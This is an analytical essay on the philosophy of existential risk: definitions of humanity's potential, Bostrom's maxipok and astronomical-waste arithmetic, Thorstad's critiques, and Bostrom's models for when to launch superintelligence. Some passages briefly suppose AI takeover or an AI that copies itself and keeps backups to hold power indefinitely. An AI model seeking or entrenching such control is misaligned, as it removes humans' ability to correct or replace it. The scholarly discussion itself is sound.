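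Whether the replacement of humans by AI would be an existential catastrophe depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and counts life as intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Capable machines could therefore continue humanity after the last human had died. If they had no conscious experience, however, the future might be wealthy but have nobody to enjoy the wealth, which Bostrom lists as a flawed realisation. A passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* shows that Ord extends "humanity" to any new moral agents we create, although his phrase "a world without humans" sounds stricter. Greaves goes further, suggesting that even unconscious AI might avert catastrophe if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

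*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres 2015) gives a case in which this breadth is disturbing. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist. Copies of it become superintelligent, kill every human, settle space and live happily. If potential means technology and growth, no existential catastrophe has happened. Bostrom can reply that a civilisation founded on one fanatic's values might realise only a small part of what is desirable. But if the killers' lives really are splendid, that reply fails, and the murder of everyone alive does not count as an existential catastrophe. Torres would define the threatened group as our present population or any future population that we care about. This gives the verdict most people want, but it makes the definition depend on whom "we" care about.

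Some recent work on AI ties existential risk more closely to human beings. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines existential risks as threats of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and contrasts this in a note with Bostrom's broader definition. Its main proposal is that AI might cause such a catastrophe either through one decisive event, such as a takeover, or through many smaller harms that accumulate until society can no longer recover.

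A ban on AI counts as a catastrophe only if it is irreversible. Bostrom's 2013 example is a stable world regime that blocks technological change, perhaps using ubiquitous surveillance and mind-control drugs. His 2002 classes of existential risk leave more room for a ban limited to AI, because people might still become posthuman through biotechnology. Even an irreversible ban could be the right choice. Bostrom accepts that one existential catastrophe may be beneficial if it prevents a worse one, and someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could reasonably prefer stagnation.

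### What "potential" means

Torres argues that no fact settles what humanity's potential is. A transhumanist may think that we fulfil it by becoming posthuman, and an anarcho-primitivist by going back to hunting and gathering. Cremer and Kemp argue more specifically that the field's standard definitions rest on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which together they call the "techno-utopian approach" and believe few people share. Their evidence on transhumanism is limited. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men, but say that nobody knows how many people outside the association would accept some of transhumanism's premises.

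Greaves considers two precise definitions of humanity's "potential", and neither accounts for how bad a lasting global dictatorship would be. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. If a dictatorship had a 1% chance of falling, the best future would remain possible, so no potential would be lost. The second is the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. This leaves out the main harm of a permanent dictatorship, which is that we do not expect people to act anything like that well under it.

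She settles on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. If a free future was certain before the takeover and is worth 100, and life under the dictatorship is worth nothing, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1. By this measure, an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction.

This definition no longer includes transhumanism. Transhumanist beliefs matter only through how valuable and how likely someone thinks posthuman futures are. A person who considers a contented, unenhanced world about as good as any other can use Greaves's definition and still deny that the happy plateau is a catastrophe.

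Bostrom defends "potential" differently. He says we may be confused about what is valuable and unable even to imagine the best outcomes, so we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Ord similarly wants humanity to reach safety before it decides what to do with its future. On this view, people on the happy plateau are not wrong to be content, but they are unfortunate because they can't reconsider.

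Cremer and Kemp object that we have to know what our potential is before we can tell what threatens it. They grant that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter. Beyond such cases, they argue, making the world safe already requires choosing between values, because a transhumanist may think it dangerous to slow technology down while someone else thinks it dangerous to speed it up. They add that Ord treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe without explaining why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, since he states his transhumanist commitments openly and readers can reject them.

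Keeping options open is a strong reason to prevent extinction, which removes every option, and to prevent regimes that nobody can remove. But this argument isn't neutral. Bostrom includes far greater technological capability among the things that would expand our options. Some people want a future in which certain technologies, including enhancement, are permanently unavailable, and keeping enhancement available rules that future out.

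Cremer and Kemp would rather study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of good and bad futures. This would make some of the science less contentious, since geologists and epidemiologists can study these causes without a theory of posthuman value. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition of existential risk is enough, because one limited to extinction leaves out permanent totalitarian rule and irreversible collapse.

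Steve Fuller, a sociologist sympathetic to transhumanism, made a very different complaint. In a 2015 piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat to guard against rather than as an opportunity.

### Maximising the chance of an OK outcome

These classifications have practical consequences because Bostrom attached a rule to them, which he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it in both 2002 and 2013 as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. He thought the loss from an existential catastrophe was so large that reducing its probability should dominate their decisions.

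Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Since we can never rule out extinction, someone who followed maximin would have to plan as though it were about to happen, which Bostrom says would mean we should all start partying.

Someone who follows maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. MacAskill and Guive Assadi attack this feature in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Let a future without the government be worth 100 if humanity survives:

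| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

The government gains one point by preventing extinction and loses five by making the surviving world worse. A follower of maxipok would still choose this government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

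The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, since there would then be little to gain except by avoiding the worthless ones. Bostrom has suggested something like this, arguing that civilisations above a certain standard might gradually converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. They also consider whether value has an upper limit that most good futures would approach, but they find it implausible that badness has a limit too, so bad futures could still differ enormously in value. A third possibility is that the best use of resources is so much better than all others that only a future devoted to it would be worth much. They are agnostic about this, and point out that groups with different values might divide up space, so the future could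 achieve any fraction of the possible value.

Their argument also requires that choices can have lasting effects even if they don't lead to catastrophe. They think AGI could make this possible, because an AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check that its goals had not changed. Groups that settle distant stars might also be able to hold them indefinitely, even against stronger attackers. Both mechanisms are speculative, as are most of the catastrophes that maxipok is meant to help us avoid.

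MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing an exclusive focus on existential risk with a focus on "grand challenges", events for which the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A commenter on *Against maxipok*, a forum version of the paper, worries that MacAskill and Assadi conflate a strong principle, which may well be false, with a useful heuristic. Bostrom's text supports the distinction, since he says that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb. Still, the rule gives the wrong answer in the world government example, and its users need some way to notice when they face a similar choice. To follow maxipok, people need to agree only on which futures are ruined, but to work on grand challenges they must also agree on how to rank the good futures, which transhumanists and anarcho-primitivists disagree about even more.

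## Cosmic endowment and astronomical value: the arithmetic and its premises

Bostrom's maxipok rule depends on how much humanity has to lose, and he first presented a figure for that loss among transhumanists. In *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, Walker (2002) told the Extropians' list about an online symposium in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he edited. The symposium opened with a paper by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published in 2003. Both men asked how many lives humanity forgoes by settling space late, but Ćirković concluded that we should hurry and Bostrom that we should be careful.

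### An astronomer's case for hurrying

Ćirković, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*, began with the late-1990s discovery that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In such a universe, nothing we send can ever reach places beyond a certain distance, so a civilisation has only a finite supply of energy. He imagined a civilisation whose astronomers at first believe that life has unlimited time. It feels no urgency until new measurements reveal the acceleration, and then it invests heavily in interstellar travel. He thought that humanity was going through a similar revolution.

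This civilisation wants to maximise its total of "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's existence. Ćirković finds it plausible that advanced civilisations would want this, but offers no moral argument that they should.

Ćirković then estimated the loss from delay. The stars of our Local Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, shine about as brightly as 10¹² suns. A civilisation that used a tenth of that energy for computing, at the temperature of empty space and the highest efficiency physics allows, could process about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits in a century. He divided this by 10²³ bits, the physicist Freeman Dyson's measure of the complexity of one human being, and got 5 × 10⁴⁶ lifetimes lost for every century of delay.

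### Two estimates of what delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) cites this result, but he wants a more conservative lower bound because no known technology comes close to using energy so efficiently. He makes two estimates of his own for the same supercluster.

| Step | Digital minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People each star can support | 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
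| People alive at once, and so lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | Over 10¹³ |

The digital estimate relies on authors whom transhumanists knew well. The figure of 10⁴² comes from "Matrioshka Brains", an unpublished manuscript by the futurist Robert Bradbury. It assumes a planet-sized computer built with the molecular nanotechnology that Drexler had described in *Nanosystems* (1992). For the brain's processing power, Bostrom cites his own earlier paper and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and takes a lower figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The biological estimate does not depend on these sources. It supposes 10¹⁰ people per star, slightly more than the Earth's present population, but it still requires people to reach the stars.

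Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge. If Bradbury's estimate were a million times too high, a century's delay would still mean 10³² fewer digital lives.

### From speed to safety

Bostrom argues that ensuring we eventually settle the supercluster matters more than settling it quickly, even though settling it one second sooner would add more lives than almost any charity could save. Our choices are likely to hasten or delay settlement by years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, whereas never settling would forfeit all of those lives.

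Suppose settled space would support people at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total. Reducing the risk of never getting there by one percentage point gains 1% of the total. One percentage point of safety is therefore worth ten million years of delay, and more if settlement would last longer. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk far ahead of everything else. (People already alive might die during the delay, so those who care mainly about them have more reason to value speed.)

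He slightly overstates the result when he says that the slightest effect on the probability of settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay reduces the total by one hundred-millionth, so a project that caused that delay and reduced the risk by only one part in ten billion would do more harm than good.

None of the transhumanist estimates affects this comparison, because the number of stars and the power of Bradbury's computers multiply both sides and cancel out. The comparison depends on how long a settled civilisation would last. If its expected lifespan were only 10,000 years, one extra percentage point of safety would be worth only a century's delay.

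Ćirković had also mentioned existential risk, but as another reason to colonise space quickly, since civilisations that have not spread are easier to destroy. Bostrom kept the transhumanists' view of how valuable space is but reversed the practical advice that had seemed to follow from it.

### How the endowment grew

In 2003 Bostrom wrote of "our great common endowment of negentropy", meaning the usable energy that stars are turning into waste heat. He called it the cosmic endowment in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that others have reposted as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses the term for the roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars that probes from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carries them away. The entry still uses 10⁴² operations per second for each star. The corresponding entry on the EA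 Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, is called "the universe's resources".

Bostrom's 2003 figures are rates of loss, but his later ones are totals for the whole future. In 2013 he estimated that the reachable universe could support 10³⁴ years of biological life, or 10⁵⁴ years of experience for emulated brains, which equals 10⁵² ordinary lifetimes. He again credited Bradbury for the estimate of computing power. In 2014 he gave totals of 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital lives.

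Newberry (2021) points out in *How many lives does the future hold?* that these totals are how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. He estimates the number of lives in several scenarios so that readers can assign their own probability to each.

| How far humanity spreads | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar system | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
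| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

The total is larger for the solar system than for Earth because the Sun gives out about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, and because Newberry expects a civilisation spread across the solar system to last billions of years instead of one million. Digital life multiplies the total by 10,000 on Earth, by 1,000 in the solar system and by a billion on the two larger scales. It would also make settling space easier, because software would survive a long voyage better than people would.

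Newberry also makes his estimate without Bradbury's computers. He assumes that machines could support a conscious life on roughly 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, and that they would use 1% of the available sunlight. That gives 10²³ minds around the Sun, compared with Bostrom's 10²⁵ per star. A longtermist can therefore get an astronomical number without assuming nanotechnology, provided that computers can be conscious.

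Newberry warns that his report is a working draft and probably contains errors. One of his examples is a sceptic who rules out leaving the solar system, sees only a one-in-10,000 chance of settling it, and expects digital minds to get a trillionth of humanity's resources. He says this sceptic should still expect 10²⁸ lives. But a one-in-10,000 chance of 10²⁷ lives gives an expected 10²³, and on his figures the digital minds add almost nothing to that.

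Greaves and MacAskill use Newberry's scenarios up to the Milky Way but choose a much lower main estimate, the 10²⁴ mentioned earlier. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, which would follow from a one-in-a-billion chance of biological settlement of the solar system and no chance of anything larger.

### Only biological humans, only on Earth

Bostrom argued in 2013 that his conclusion holds even without space settlement or software minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 100 million lives.

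Greaves and MacAskill get their Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴ by assuming ten billion lives per century for a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same number by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gets much smaller numbers in two ways. If every century carries some risk of extinction, humanity probably won't survive into most later centuries. Population might also shrink. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

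The table below shows what a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth under each assumption. The last column gives the most one should pay for it if malaria nets can save a life for $4,000.

| Assumption about life on Earth | Future lives | Lives gained | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million | $400 billion |
| Ten billion lives per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 million | $4 billion |
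| The same, with a 1% extinction risk each century | 10¹² | 10,000 | $40 million |
| The same, with a 20% extinction risk each century | 4 × 10¹⁰ | A few hundred | $1–2 million |
| Low fertility, with no extinction risk | 2–3 × 10¹⁰ | A few hundred | About $1 million |

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a reduction of this size costs about $1 million through AI safety, $5.5 billion through pandemic preparedness and over $3 trillion through finding asteroids. Pandemic work is therefore a good buy only in the first row. AI safety is a very good buy in the first three rows and close to break-even in the last two. Leaving out space and digital minds doesn't refute the case for AI safety, but makes it depend on ordinary questions about birth rates and later dangers.

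The demographic objection also makes digital minds more important to the larger estimates. If families have fewer than two children on average, there won't be 10³⁶ people even if there is room for them. Thorstad leaves digital populations out of his calculation partly because they might grow quite differently.

### The argument's premises

With space settlement included, the argument for putting safety first needs roughly these premises:

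1. The value of good lives adds up, however many there are.
2. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it.
3. If humanity survives its present dangers, it will probably last and grow.
4. A tiny chance of an enormous good is worth its probability multiplied by its size.
5. If our descendants do not use the stars, nobody else will.

In Bostrom's version of the claim that value adds up, value could include friendship, character and beauty as well as pleasure. Some goods, such as diversity, may grow little once the population is large, but the conclusion holds if another important part of value keeps growing.

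Some moral philosophers reply that small benefits to enormous numbers of people can't outweigh a large loss to a few. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. Fighting would make almost no difference to any other individual's prospects, yet it may still be a duty, apparently because so many people have something at stake. They concede that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. One could therefore still hold that rescuing such people comes first.

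Bostrom also assumes that the extra lives would be worth living, because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could make them so. But a civilisation with that ability might not choose to use it. Greaves and MacAskill accept that if the future would be bad on balance, preventing extinction would not be good. Work on AI could still be worthwhile, since it might improve a civilisation that will exist in any case.

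### Discounting the future

Economists often count future benefits for less than present ones. Bostrom says that his conclusion can survive "some degree" of such discounting, but Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest annual discount on well-being would defeat theirs. The arithmetic supports Greaves and MacAskill. At 1% a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ as much as a life today, so 10³⁸ lives in a century that far away would together count for less than one present life.

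Greaves and MacAskill reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists are less united. In one survey of experts on discounting, 38% agreed with a zero rate. Some philosophers think it is permissible to care more about our contemporaries, just as it is to care more about our friends, but Greaves and MacAskill doubt that this justifies a discount steep enough to undermine longtermism.

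A better reason to count distant benefits for less is that the people who would enjoy them may never exist. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics discounted future benefits for this reason, assuming an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Even someone who thinks all generations matter equally has to allow for that risk.

### Whether the danger will pass

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the expected value of the future depends on extinction risk in later centuries. If each century of human life has value *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This is four centuries' worth of life at a risk of 20% per century, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

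Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, including the value of the later centuries we can then expect. The reduction is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on the level of risk. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only as much as one more century of life. In this model, then, a higher present risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, though people who warn that the risk is very high often think it does.

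Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing risk more valuable, though much less so when risk is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries like ours when *r* is 20%, and five million when *r* is 0.02%.

Settling the galaxy would make the population grow far faster than that. Thorstad calculates that with a galaxy-wide population of 10²⁵ per century and a 20% risk per century, the expected number of lives would still be 4 × 10²⁵, more than Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. But this calculation treats the galaxy as full from the start. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross it. Even at a risk of 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

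Thorstad therefore thinks that people who believe present risk is high need the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the danger will last only a few centuries and that humanity, if it survives them, will be almost safe from extinction afterwards. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century from then on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of life, even without growth. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth three. Similarly, someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend should take great care, but someone who faces it every day for a year will almost certainly die and might do better to enjoy the time left.

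Risk might fall for several reasons. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds this idea too lacking in detail to support so large a drop. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes more of the risk than consumption does, and that governments may not spend as sensibly as the model requires.

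Space settlement is another possible reason, since one asteroid or pandemic would not kill people on many worlds. It offers less protection against a hostile AI that can also travel. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that even a civilisation confined to Earth might last some 500 million years, and he has also modelled one that expands at a tenth of the speed of light. According to Thorstad, spending on survival beats spending on global health in that model if the extinction risk is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad then assumes that each colony develops for a thousand years before sending out more ships, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

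Finally, a superintelligent AI might take control and keep every other danger in check. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper. Greaves and MacAskill think that an AI in charge of civilisation could stay in power as long as civilisation lasts. For someone who believes that risk is high today and expects AI to end it, the value of the far future depends on superintelligence.

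### Tiny chances of enormous value

In 2013 Bostrom gave his total of 10⁵² digital lives a 1% chance of being correct. On that basis, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth about 10³⁰ lives. (He says 10²⁰, which is lower than his own premises imply.) He concluded that the tiniest reduction in risk might be worth more than saving a billion people for certain, but admitted in a note that moral theories of this kind have unresolved problems with extremely small probabilities.

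Many people think something is wrong with this reasoning. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles when the possible benefit is large enough.

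Avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning than the one before but a vastly better prize. Anyone who prefers the safe first gamble to the long shot at the end must at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much better the prize, which seems too timid.

Greaves and MacAskill also think a whole society need not take such extreme gambles. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. People wear bicycle helmets to avoid smaller risks. But a donor who gives $10,000 of the billion changes the probability by about one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that the worry about fanaticism may apply to individuals.

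That reply deals with the small chance that an action prevents a catastrophe, but someone might also have only a tiny credence that a galactic civilisation is possible. Greaves and MacAskill share the concern that the whole argument could rest on such credences, so they also calculate with smaller populations. The doomsday argument gives a reason to keep the credence low. If humanity will have 10³⁰ members in total, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for us to be among the first 10¹¹ or so. Newberry replies that a larger population also makes any given observer more likely to exist, and under one disputed rule this exactly cancels the effect.

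We may also be wrong about which actions help. A medieval longtermist might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity by force, and would probably not have thought of promoting science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people must act on the possibilities they know of, and that their probabilities already allow for ignorance. But they list this problem among the weakest points in their case, along with fanaticism and their estimates of what the spending achieves.

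Their calculations also apply to one additional dollar, spent while few others work on these risks. They are not sure that strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on reducing these risks. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments support from a more expansive one that would require much larger investments.

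### If others settle the stars

On the total view, a happy alien life counts as much as a happy human one. If another civilisation would fill the same galaxies with equally good lives, our extinction would not waste those galaxies. Ćirković assumes that we are the first technological civilisation in the supercluster. For his 2014 total, Bostrom assumes that there are no extraterrestrial civilisations in the observable universe.

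In 2003 Bostrom had been more careful, limiting his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster (also called the Local Supercluster) because a larger region is more likely to contain places that others will settle before we can reach them. Even if there were a 99% chance that aliens would use the supercluster just as well, each century of delay would still lose an expected 10³⁶ digital lives. This is a good reply if we are unsure whether anyone else will settle the supercluster, but it again relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous number.

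## Defeating death soon or reducing extinction risk first

The total view would accept a ten-million-year delay in exchange for one percentage point of safety, but such a delay is no use to anyone now alive. Most people alive today will die of ageing unless someone learns to stop it within a few decades, so they have a strong interest in speed, while later generations gain far more from safety. Bostrom has argued from both points of view, and in 2026 he calculated how much risk the living should accept.

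### The dragon

In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2005) imagines a dragon that demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. The king's officials send it the old, who are as healthy as the young but have at least had a few decades of life. People come to accept the tribute as a fact of nature. When engineers propose a missile, the king's adviser on morality objects that the finitude of life is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. A small boy replies that the dragon took his grandmother and he wants her back. Bostrom says the adviser's phrases come, mostly verbatim, from real opponents of life extension, and he cites Leon Kass.

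Bostrom argues that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon. He says our situation with ageing is like theirs in every way that matters morally, so we have compelling reasons to get rid of ageing. He wants to add years of health, not years of frailty, and he estimates that delay leads to about 70 deaths a minute.

This is a good answer to anyone who accepts ageing because it is natural or familiar, since the dragon was both. It deals less well with the consequences of success. Bostrom raises overpopulation at the end but leaves the people of the fable to solve it. A total utilitarian might also think the dragon less terrible than the boy does. Couples in the fable often have a dozen children, so the population does not shrink, and on the total view a new happy life can make up for a lost one, although it cannot replace the boy's grandmother for him.

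The fable also contains a choice between speed and safety. A week before the planned launch, the chief engineer tells the king that the missile is ready. Firing it at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years, causing about 146 million more deaths at 100,000 a day. The king orders another round of checks, which is the right choice if a week of checking lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. After the dragon dies, he regrets that the project did not start years earlier. Less is at stake in his decision than in one that risks extinction, though, because a missed shot cannot kill everyone.

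### What Bostrom conceded in 2003

Bostrom wrote the first version of the fable in 2001, two years before he published "Astronomical Waste". In the last part of that paper, he considers what its argument means for a utilitarian with a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad because it would cut short the lives of some six billion existing people, by perhaps 40 years on average. Bostrom puts this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

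The stakes are much higher if some people now alive could survive to enjoy the settlement of space. New technology might halt ageing in time, and Bostrom thinks technological forecasts are too unreliable to justify putting the chance below about 1%. He grants that extra money soon adds little to well-being, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer life and greater mental powers, and the value of these may not diminish in the same way. If their value does not diminish, even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years is worth far more to someone than the rest of a natural lifespan.

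People alive today could miss out on much longer lives by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age while others work to make the world safe. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian, unlike a total utilitarian, has to balance safety against speed, but he did not say where the balance lay.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out when superintelligence should be built. He compares building it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing superintelligence is not safe either.

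His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly a life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

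(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version allows for how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, a person can expect about 1/*m* more years, so launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

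If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60 instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good, it would rise to about 67%.

The threshold changes a great deal if we discount later years of life, if life is better after the launch, or if extra years matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom gives the first row of the table below, and the other rows follow from his formulas.

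| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable risk if people would live 1,400 more years | Highest acceptable risk if they would live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 33% |
| Also a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 15% |
| Also life twice as good after the launch | 72% | 58% |
| Also diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 47% |

The 97% figure is the least robust number in the paper. Discounting future years at 3% a year more than halves it, because 1,400 years then count for only about 33 undiscounted years. If superintelligence made life neither longer nor better, the acceptable risk would be zero. This argument for speed depends on the transhumanist hope that technology can defeat ageing or greatly improve life, though not on space settlement or uploading.

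The model also has no outcome worse than death. If a botched launch could leave people alive and miserable, the thresholds would be lower.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Anyone who thinks the first is worse, because nobody would be left to carry on, cares about something besides the life expectancy of people alive now.

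### How long to wait

In practice, people can also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom's next model assumes that each year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by a constant percentage. But about 2.5% of people die during each of those years.

If the risk is 19% and falling by a tenth each year, another year's work would lower it by about two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people would die, and each of them would otherwise have had an 81% chance of a very long life, so the loss would also be about two points. The gain and the loss balance, so this is the moment to launch. In symbols, if *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

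The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the second column comes from this formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
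| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait is short when safety work progresses quickly, because the work is soon done. When it barely progresses, waiting achieves little, and launching at once is best even if the chance of killing everyone is 50%. The best wait is longest when progress is moderate, or when the risk is very high and falls slowly.

A 3% discount rate makes people willing to wait longer before the launch, because it reduces the value of the long life they stand to gain. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the discount raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. But no improvement in quality, however large, justifies an immediate launch in every case, because people who want to reach a wonderful future also want to maximise their chance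 of getting there. When the future is much better than the present, discounting can have the opposite effect and make people want to launch sooner.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to longer life, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. He takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics, and it is fairly weak. Someone with the preferences he uses would still accept a risk of death of up to 40% to double the (discounted) life ahead of them. Many people would surely refuse that too.

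The best date also depends on who is choosing. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then by the formula someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is down to 13%, while someone with ten years left should accept 48%. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worse off would favour an earlier launch. He considers the contrary view that a person who has lived 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. He thinks people believe this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to remove.

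### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A more elaborate model divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system and use its help. He assumes the risk then falls at 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows. Over those 16 months the risk would drop by nearly half. At 5% a year, the rate he uses for the period before AGI in some scenarios, the same drop would take almost 13 years.

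On these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be built quickly and then held back for a while before launch. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. If nobody can speed up its arrival, the best pause is about nine months. If people can, the best plan is to build AGI at once and pause for 16 months, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years.

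The king in the fable did much the same, racing to build the missile and then checking it again before firing. But the advice to hurry depends on the assumed burst of progress, which Bostrom supports with reasons but no data. If researchers learned little from having the finished system, or if the lead over competitors were too short for a pause, there would be less reason to hurry.

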